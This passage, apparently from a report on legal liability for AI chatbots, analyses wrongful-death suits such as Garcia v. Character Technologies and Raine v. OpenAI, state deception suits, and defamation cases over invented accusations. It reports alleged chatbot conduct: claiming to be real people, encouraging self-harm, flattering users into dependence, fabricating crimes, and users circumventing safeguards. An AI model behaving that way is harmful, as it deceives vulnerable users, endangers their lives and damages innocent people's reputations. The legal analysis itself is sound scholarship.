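A lawsuit over a death is much harder to decide than a refund dispute, which can depend on two contradictory web pages. The family has to connect months of private conversation with what the user did, and show that the company should be held responsible. Most of the defendants are developers that also run their own chatbots, so they cannot blame a separate deployer for carelessness.

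No court seems to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury yet. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found no such decision by 25 October 2026 in the federal court records and attorneys general's filings he could read. His survey leaves out many state courts, but newspapers would very likely have reported such a verdict. The most detailed ruling so far is a May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which decided only that most of a mother's claims could go ahead.

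### What the judge decided in Garcia

Character.AI is an app for talking to chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, started using it in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

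The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before anyone had given evidence. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether they plausibly support a legal claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) therefore contains no finding that the app caused Sewell's death or that it worked as Garcia described.

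Conway dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because she did not consider the defendants' alleged conduct legally outrageous enough and they had not directed it at Garcia herself. The claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices survived.

Negligence requires a duty of care. Conway applied a Florida rule that anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and is in a position to control it, must take precautions. This rule is broader than the duty a hospital owes to a patient in its custody, which Garcia could not rely on because the company never had custody of Sewell. Garcia alleged that the company created such a risk by releasing the app. Under the rule, the company did not need to foresee a particular message, which answers part of Matthias's worry about machines whose individual errors nobody can predict.

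### Why the app counted as a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and the usual legal examples are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. American courts generally refuse to extend it to words and images. One court rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. But a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone, because the injured person claimed that the app distracted drivers and didn't object to any ideas it expressed.

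Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's design complaints were that the company didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the Characters to have human mannerisms. What the Characters said about sex and suicide was content, though Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

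In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thought that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment stopped the government from requiring them. That argument became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, although the ruling did not concern companion apps.

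Conway's distinction seems workable for the age checks, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. Its application to the human mannerisms is much less clear. When a Character writes "Uhm", the word is both a design choice and part of a reply. Perhaps the best way to preserve the distinction is to ask whether a feature appears in most conversations, whatever their subject, or whether the complaint is about one sentence. A habit of agreeing with users would then count as design, but a particular remark about death would not.

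The Hangzhou court objected that a general-purpose chatbot has no single use to test. That objection matters less under this approach, because an app that lets children register without an age check can fail a test of that feature, whatever else people use the app for.

### Text with no speaker behind it

Garcia's main complaint about the design was that it made the Characters seem human. They stuttered to show nervousness, and three dots appeared as if they were typing. Many insisted that they were real people when users asked. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) said that chatbots had manipulated her son and that an AI company had designed them "to seem human". She described the chatbots as harming him, but she blamed the company for how they were designed.

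Employees at Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on an earlier model called LaMDA, had raised a related concern. They feared that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text" because people expect words to express the intentions of somebody accountable for them. Conway used this concern to describe the alleged defect, which was that the human-like design had led Sewell to give the text too much meaning, even though a Character is not accountable for anything it "says".

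On this theory, the company was at fault for making a chatbot that seemed like a person. Garcia had to prove that her son believed the chatbot was someone real and that the company had encouraged this belief, but not that the model had desires.

In Joo's experiments, giving an AI a name and hobbies raised people's estimates of its mind only modestly. That finding may not apply to Sewell, who spent about ten months talking to the Characters, because Joo's participants only read a short story about somebody else's AI. Causation would still have been difficult to prove at trial, since a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, attributed his troubles to social media.

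The claim for deceptive trade practices came closest to treating the Characters' words as the company's own false statements. Conway let it proceed because some Characters had said they were real people and Garcia alleged that Sewell believed them. Garcia had not alleged that Sewell believed the "therapist" Characters held real licences. Goldman objects that such statements are part of a game, not marketing. His objection is reasonable when a Character claims to rule a fictional kingdom, but less so when a user sincerely asks whether he is talking to a person.

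The failure-to-warn claim depended more on Garcia's own conduct. She alleged that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants said she should have shown that she usually read warnings or restricted her son's use of technology. Conway did not require this so early in the case. At trial, though, evidence that Garcia had failed to read a warning or already knew the risks would have defeated the claim.

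### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case. They relied on users' right to receive the app's output, not on the company's own right to speak. Conway let them make that argument, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of the young men it was not allowed to serve. But the argument could succeed only if the app's output counted as speech.

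In Conway's view, speech has to express something. The defendants had compared the Characters to video game characters and people on social media, where the First Amendment does apply, without properly explaining the similarity. She found a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media sites remove posts more helpful. Barrett reasoned that when a company writes a rule against a certain view, the software that applies the rule carries out the company's choice, but when the company just tells a language model to remove anything "hateful", it is less clear that a person has chosen to exclude any particular view. Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like the second case, and at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

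The judge did not rule out that the chatbot's output was speech, and the defendants could have raised the question again with evidence. In its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE notes that they had no automatic right to an immediate appeal and calls the judge's analysis cursory.

Goldman considers it obvious that words strung together are speech, and thinks Conway should have asked who the speaker was. That seems the better question, but both sides had reasons to avoid it. The company relied on its listeners' rights, so it did not have to admit to publishing anything, which Goldman thinks could help it in other kinds of lawsuit, such as defamation. Garcia argued that the text had no speaker. Conway remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no constitutional rights, though Goldman points out that nobody had claimed otherwise.

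Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a defender of protecting chatbots' output, who says that otherwise the government could restrict what chatbots say about gender or interracial marriage. This is a good reason to limit censorship, but it has less bearing on a claim that a company let a 14-year-old into an unsuitable app. That claim could succeed even if every word of the conversations were protected.

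### Google as the maker of a component

Google did not sell or run Character.AI, so the claim against it raised the question of when a supplier is liable for another company's chatbot. In 2021 Google had refused to let Shazeer and De Freitas release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied the company with computing power from May 2023, and in August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both founders.

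Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The maker took a substantial part in building the component into the product, doing so made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Conway said the claim would fail if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia had also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway found that these allegations, if true, were enough to support the claim.

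The allegation about processors is the weakest of these. Every chatbot needs computing power, and renting it out does not normally involve deciding how a model should talk to teenagers. Conway herself cited a case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn but had not taken a substantial part in building them into the car. The allegation about the model's origin matters more, because the model produced the human-like replies. Garcia made it "on information and belief", meaning that she believed it but could not yet prove it.

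Goldman fears that any company supplying a model for other people's products could become strictly liable for all the harm those products do, and that developers would respond by keeping their models to themselves. Conway's order does not go that far. A developer that sold the pet-shop chain a standard model and did not help set up the chatbot would not have taken a substantial part in integrating the model into it. The developer could still be liable if the model itself was defective, and nobody has settled what counts as a defect in a general-purpose model. It is still reasonable to expect plaintiffs to argue next for the broader liability Goldman fears.

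Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. That claim required actual knowledge of wrongdoing, not just carelessness, and Conway thought the employees' warnings about LaMDA could show such knowledge. The warnings dated from before the app existed, and the two companies might have dealt with the problem since, but a judge cannot consider evidence of that when ruling on a motion to dismiss.

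### Settlement and bankruptcy

These claims were never tested at trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot refile it. The terms are not in the court record. According to Moen, a filing in a New York case describes a "global settlement" between the same defendants and numerous claimants. A settlement may reflect fear of losing, the cost of a trial or a wish for privacy, so it shows little about who was at fault.

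By then, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called the 2025 change an extraordinary step and said it was in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before the final dismissal. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company named high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities", in a court filing partly reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. The lawsuits evidently contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company's service was also expensive to run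 and did not bring in enough money.

The bankruptcy makes the component-maker theory more important for future plaintiffs, because if the company that ran the chatbot has no money, a family may have nobody to collect from except a supplier such as Google.

The bankruptcy also puts the conversation records up for sale. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, reports a $10 million offer for the consumer platform and its user data, which include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected. Transcripts make it much easier to trace what went wrong, as Cooper and colleagues would want, but they also contain some of the users' most private writing.

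### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself that April. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to a summary of their complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and it went on to encourage self-harm and even instruct him in it.

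According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), part of the product claim is that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Hamm and Hangzhou courts disagreed about what people expect of a chatbot. California also lets plaintiffs argue that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and it helps their case to show that a safer design was available. The Raines say one was, because OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but, they allege, chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

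OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. It acknowledged that its systems had not always behaved as intended "in sensitive situations" (also quoted in the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*) and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had said much the same about Bing in 2023.

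But in its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said that, to the extent the harm had any identifiable cause, it was his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbade anyone under 18 to use the service without a parent's consent, and forbade everyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

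Some of this defense is worth considering. If a user repeatedly disguises his purpose to get past a safeguard, the company has at least tried to protect him, and someone who was already in danger might have died without the chatbot. The number of referrals is harder to interpret, because it shows both that the safeguard often worked and that the conversations continued after ChatGPT's systems had repeatedly detected danger.

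The defence is weakest in its use of the word "unforeseeable". OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm because it expected some people to try it. California's consumer-expectations test covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, so forbidding a use that a company can foresee does little to protect it. The rule on parental consent has a similar problem, since a rule that the company does not check will keep out few 16-year-olds.

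The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. This is persuasive about the conversations themselves, because ChatGPT is made for conversation. It is less persuasive about any deliberate attempt to get round a safeguard, and a court would need the full transcripts to distinguish such attempts from ordinary use. Even if a California jury found misuse, it could reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault instead of rejecting the claim.

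### Section 230

OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that has protected websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

This protection fits chatbots badly because the company's own model composes the replies. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not cover text generated by AI. A company might answer that the model learned from other people's writing and was responding to the user's words. That argument would have been stronger for Character.AI than for OpenAI, because Character.AI's users invent many of its Characters. But Garcia alleged that even those Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. A short description written by another user also does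 not explain every later reply.

The Section 230 defence looks weak for chatbots, but it is safer to call it untested in the cases over deaths. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have already rejected it, but Garcia does not support that, since Conway never mentions the law in her order.

The Section 230 defence is hard to reconcile with the free-speech defence. Section 230 applies only if the words come from somebody other than the company, while the First Amendment argument is strongest when the company is expressing itself through the model. Lawyers may plead conflicting defences, but a judge who accepts one of these will find it harder to accept the other.

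### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI from four California counties, including the Raines' (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Coordination puts separate lawsuits with similar issues before one judge, so that the company does not have to hand over the same documents twelve times and different judges do not contradict each other on whether ChatGPT is a product.

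OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, perhaps because his case was already several months ahead of most of the others. The order paused all twelve cases and stopped further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. As a result, no court has yet tested the misuse defence, which drew much attention in 2025.

In their request, the plaintiffs objected to five features of ChatGPT's design: a memory that stored intimate details, human mannerisms that conveyed empathy, a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, constant prompts to keep talking, and availability at all hours. They argued that these features made people dependent on ChatGPT and could replace human relationships. The list is broader than Garcia's because it includes memory and availability, which are useful to most people and dangerous, if at all, only in combination with the other features.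 A jury might accept that ChatGPT flattered people too much without accepting that its memory was a defect.

According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original consolidation request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of those five rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, arguing that a company that breaks such a law is negligent for that reason alone. This is harder to argue than defective design because a model cannot commit a crime. Although its replies may read like encouragement, the plaintiffs would have to identify a deliberate act by people at OpenAI.

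Newer lawsuits use other legal theories. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

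### When the victim was not the user

Two sets of cases involve the death of someone who had not been talking to the chatbot. One concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over those deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He decided only that related state court cases would not resolve every claim, and did not rule on whether OpenAI was at fault.

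The other concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

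The misuse defence is stronger here because the user committed a serious crime against other people, and courts are generally reluctant to hold one party liable for another's violence. OpenAI's point about knowledge is less conclusive, because Conway's reasoning in Garcia required a foreseeable general risk, not knowledge of one user's intentions. If a company can foresee that some users will discuss planned attacks, it may owe people some precautions even though it cannot identify the attacker.

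The precautions OpenAI could reasonably have been expected to take depend on what the gunman wrote. If he only asked ordinary questions about the campus, a system that flagged them would also report many innocent students. If he described his plan, OpenAI would have to explain why its systems did not detect it. A duty to warn would also require the company to read or scan more private conversations, which would reduce other users' privacy.

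### State lawsuits over safety claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that the chatbot is unsafe, that it played a part in mass shootings and that some users killed themselves because of it. It also seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages.

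The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists what the states regard as a façade of safety: the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it claimed for its app. The states also cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers. Some of the claims extend beyond deaths to children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents that hacked other systems.

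A deception claim avoids several of the problems in the families' lawsuits. The states can point to sentences that people at OpenAI wrote or approved, so there is no dispute about who was speaking. The claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's replies are speech, and under some states' laws it may not require proof that any particular conversation caused a death. The deaths are mainly evidence that OpenAI's statements about safety were false.

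The theory has drawbacks too. "Safe" is vague, and OpenAI can argue that nobody took it to mean that no user would ever be harmed. Penalties would normally go to the states, not to the bereaved. And if the only wrong is a false promise, OpenAI could promise less, publish franker warnings and have a better defence next time without changing ChatGPT. To address this, the states also challenge the flattery and imitation of emotion that they say OpenAI uses to keep people dependent. No court has ruled on any of these suits.

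### How the theories divide the blame

| Theory or defence | Design | Warnings and safety claims | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design (Garcia, Raine and the coordinated cases) | The main fault: a human-like manner, flattery, missing age checks | A warning may not excuse a bad design | Someone the design harmed, whose own fault may reduce the damages | Part of the product, and perhaps the defective part |
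| Failure to warn (Garcia) | Dangerous, but perhaps acceptable with a proper warning | The main fault | A user or parent who ignored a warning or knew the risk has a weaker claim | The source of a danger that the company should have disclosed |
| Component maker (the claim against Google) | A fault the supplier shares if its part was defective or it helped to build it in | Not central | Treated as in a design case | The component |
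| Misuse (OpenAI's answer in Raine) | Adequate for permitted uses | The terms of use and referrals to help count in the company's favour | The main cause of the harm | A tool that the user misused |
| No duty (OpenAI in the Florida State case) | Not the cause of the crime | No duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack | A criminal whose plan OpenAI says it could not have known | Not a source of knowledge about the plan |
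| Deception (the eight states) | Evidence that the safety claims were false | The main fault | A consumer or parent whom the company misled | Evidence of the same kind |

A company that loses a claim over its product's design has to change the product, while one that loses over its warnings can change a notice. If the misuse defence succeeds, it mostly encourages stricter terms of use. Families therefore have good reason to put the design claim first, even though it is the hardest of these claims to prove.

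None of the legal theories allows a jury to assign any fault to the model, so the shift of blame towards victims and users that Nguyen and colleagues observed could matter a good deal in these lawsuits. In a case like Raine, the victim is also the user.

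## Who answers when a chatbot defames someone

Someone falsely accused by a chatbot may never have used it. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about a local piano teacher, and it replies that a court convicted her in 2019 of stealing from her pupils' homes. No such conviction exists. The parent cancels the lessons, and a month later a neighbour tells the teacher why.

Defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements that damage their reputation. It developed around authors and editors, so liability often depends on what the publisher knew about the truth of the words. When a chatbot writes the statement, courts do not treat the model as knowing or intending anything, and none of the company's staff saw the statement.

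### What the teacher would have to prove

The teacher first needs a false statement of fact, and "convicted in 2019" reads like one. The company could argue that it warns users about mistakes, so no sensible reader would take the reply as fact. That argument is awkward for a company that promotes its chatbot as a source of information.

She also has to show publication, meaning that the statement reached someone other than her. One parent is enough, but she may want to show that it spread further. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that a chatbot's answers vary between users and that perhaps only one person sees each answer. If the teacher asks the chatbot about herself and gets the same accusation, that reply is not publication, although it suggests what others may have read.

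In the United States, a person suing for defamation must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that it acted out of spite.

Finally, on damage, the cancelled lessons are a real loss if the parent will confirm why they were cancelled. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which Tedone thinks would be hard to show if the only reader did not believe the statement.

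### Walters v. OpenAI

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes a 2023 exchange in which Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then supplied a link, and it replied that it could not open documents. After further attempts, it produced a summary anyway, which identified the radio host Mark Walters as the foundation's treasurer and said he was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

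Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI argued early on that a reply to a user was not publication, but the court refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Cason first held that the reply did not state "actual facts" about Walters, based on how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and had read that ChatGPT could not open the link and that it had no information from the period of the lawsuit. He also did not believe the accusation.

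Five months earlier, a legal clinic at New York University had urged the court not to treat such warnings as decisive. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, noted that ChatGPT had soon contradicted its own warning by replying, "Yes, I can read the document you provided", and later calling its invention a "genuine legal complaint". They also cited the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that a newspaper cannot escape libel suits by printing a notice that it is sometimes inaccurate. This is a strong objection to a general rule that warnings protect the company, but it matters less for Riehl, who had a copy of the real complaint.

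The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. Cason replied that this amounted to strict liability, since no amount of care would then protect a company that operated a language model. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading". The warnings counted in OpenAI's favour here too, as a sign of care.

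Cason's answer works against such a broad claim. Walters might have done better with a narrower one, such as that a product that cannot open a link should not summarise the document behind it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, adds that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Walters also had to prove actual malice, because Cason considered him a public figure on gun rights. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this reply would probably be false.

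The third ground was the lack of damage. Walters admitted that he had suffered none and was not seeking compensation for any. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first.

The piano teacher's case differs on nearly every point. The parent believed the chatbot, the teacher lost income, and she is not a public figure. But she would still need evidence that the company had been careless, which is expensive to get.

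### Cancelled contracts in Minnesota

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, says it suffered losses, unlike Walters. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. It blames AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, and sued Google in March 2025.

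The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the accusation in Google's summary was false. If so, a correction from the victim may not repair the damage. The complaint also alleges that the summary cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. This could help Wolf River's case, because citations make a statement look checked and because the company can ask why Google did not test whether the cited pages supported it.

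The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, though customers may have cancelled for other reasons. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. He did not consider whether Google had defamed anyone.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

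Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, sued Meta in 2025 over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements generated between 14 August and 17 October. They included accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

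Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce these statements and had not named anyone they misled. His lawyer called this "victim blaming", according to Brittain (2025), *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. This misuse defence has a better legal basis than OpenAI's in *Raine*, because if Starbuck typed all the prompts himself and nobody else saw the replies, there was no publication, regardless of who was at fault.

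On 24 July 2026 the judge let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* continue. The opinion (Adams, 2026) applies Delaware's rule that a claim survives at this stage if success is possible, even if not probable. That standard is lower than the one Garcia had to meet in federal court. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

To show that the false statements had reached other people, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about statements Google's AI had generated for them. He also cited an "admission" generated by the chatbot that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the chatbot a source of constant falsehoods and then believe its figure. Adams answered that the system might keep such a count and might have reported it correctly.

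That is possible but unlikely, because a model does not normally receive records of other people's conversations and can invent a seven-digit number as easily as a criminal conviction. The same problem weakens Starbuck's most striking evidence of malice, another generated "admission", which said Google had given its AI a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people its executives disagreed with. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asks what happens when a chatbot "rats out its maker". The admission will probably not matter much unless Google's own documents support it. Like Grok's generated apologies, it is not a statement by the company.

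Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence because people received them. American law requires a plaintiff to "bring home" actual malice to the individuals responsible for a publication, so showing that the organisation as a whole had the relevant information is not enough. Starbuck first complained on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive. An employee contacted him that day, and in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Those complaints concerned Bard, a chatbot that Google has since merged into Gemini.

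He then sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which Google's legal department received. All 22 statements came later. Adams had not seen the letters, but thought they might have listed the same accusations and reached staff who could have stopped the accusations but did nothing. She acknowledged that the responsible individuals may be difficult to find because running such a system is a team effort. This is again Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and it could decide the case.

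The dates help Starbuck only partly. It is reasonable to expect a repair within two months of the second letter, but two days is very soon. Google also could not predict from a letter about one invented crime which crime the model would invent next. Starbuck's best example may be the claim about the Capitol, which Google's AI generated on four days in August. If the letters mentioned that claim, Google will have to explain why it kept appearing.

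Adams did not follow *Walters*, because Cason had evidence of the warnings Riehl saw and how he understood the reply. Adams did not yet have such evidence about the people who read about Starbuck. Delaware also does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation.

Two related suits from June 2026 involve a subtler error. America's securities regulator had accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a crypto token sale. A court found only that he had failed to register the sale, and he settled without admitting the allegations. Google's and X's AI tools generated statements that a federal court had found him responsible for deception or fraud, and allegedly continued to do so after he told both companies of the mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth American suits over defamatory AI output. Notifying the company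 should be more useful in such a case, because the error is specific and the company can check it against the court's ruling.

### Injunctions in Hamburg and Munich

German courts have moved faster, mainly because they were deciding whether a company had to stop spreading a claim, not whether it had to pay damages. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money, including Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any. Seven weeks later, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

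In barely a page of reasoning, the court held that xAI was responsible for Grok's statements as the operator of the account, and had in any case adopted them as its own by presenting them there. It made no difference that a machine had written them. The judges thought users would give the statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. They did not discuss what anyone at xAI knew.

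The court issued this preliminary order without an oral hearing, and xAI offered no evidence about Campact's funding. The order therefore shows that a German court will attribute a chatbot's words to its operator, but not how the court would treat a well-argued defence. Publication was also easy to establish because Grok had posted its reply in public. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court claimed jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

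Google contested a case in Munich over AI Overviews that associated companies with fraud. One answer had a section on the "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme" and another on what readers could do about it. A search made after the companies had formally warned Google produced much the same text, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The judges held that Google had published an independent answer rather than a list of links, because the summary combined material in a way that no single source did.

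Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the overview "a self-contained statement", as quoted by DW. Its judgment of 28 May 2026 prohibits Google from repeating the accusations (LG München I, 2026). Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

### Ways of assigning fault without a guilty mind

The German approach treats the output as the company's own statement. This would suit the piano teacher if she mainly wanted the accusation to stop, because she would not have to find out how the model works or what its engineers knew. It would be less useful for getting compensation in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held since 1974 that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. Treating the sentence as the company's own establishes who published it, but not whether anyone was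 careless. If courts didn't consider carelessness, they would be imposing the strict liability that Cason rejected.

A second approach is to look for fault in the company's decisions about the product. Musser and colleagues suggest borrowing from product liability to judge the design before release, and from the law on supervising agents to judge what the company did afterwards. The teacher could argue that the company should not have let its chatbot report a private person's criminal record unless a source supported the claim. As in *Garcia*, it would be enough that the company could foresee the general risk.

 

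Such a claim would be expensive to prove, though, because it would take experts to show that a safer design was practicable. Walters lost partly because he had none. Few lawyers would take the case if the damages were only the price of some piano lessons. The remedy would benefit other people more than the teacher, since a chatbot that needs a source before it reports a conviction is safer for everyone.

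The third approach blames the company only if it fails to act after a complaint. This deals most directly with the missing state of mind, because once the teacher has written to the company, somebody there can know that the accusation is false. It also takes fairly little work, since she can identify the sentence and point out that there is no court record, and the company can block the claim without retraining the model.

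But the first parent has already left, and the teacher found out only by luck. Under a pure notice rule, she would get nothing for that loss. The rule also needs some protection against abuse, because a teacher who really had stolen from her pupils could send the same letter. A crude filter that blocks the teacher's name would also affect anyone who shares it. By late 2024, certain names made ChatGPT stop altogether, according to a report that Musser and colleagues cite.

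The legal approach also affects which company is held responsible. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all ran their own models in these cases, so the courts did not have to choose between developer and deployer. If the parent had used a chatbot on a music school's website, the Hamburg reasoning would hold the school responsible because it presented the reply as its own. A claim about design would mostly be against the developer. A notice rule would apply to whichever of them received the letter and was able to block the accusation, so the teacher would be wise to write to both.

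## How developers and deployers pass the cost to each other

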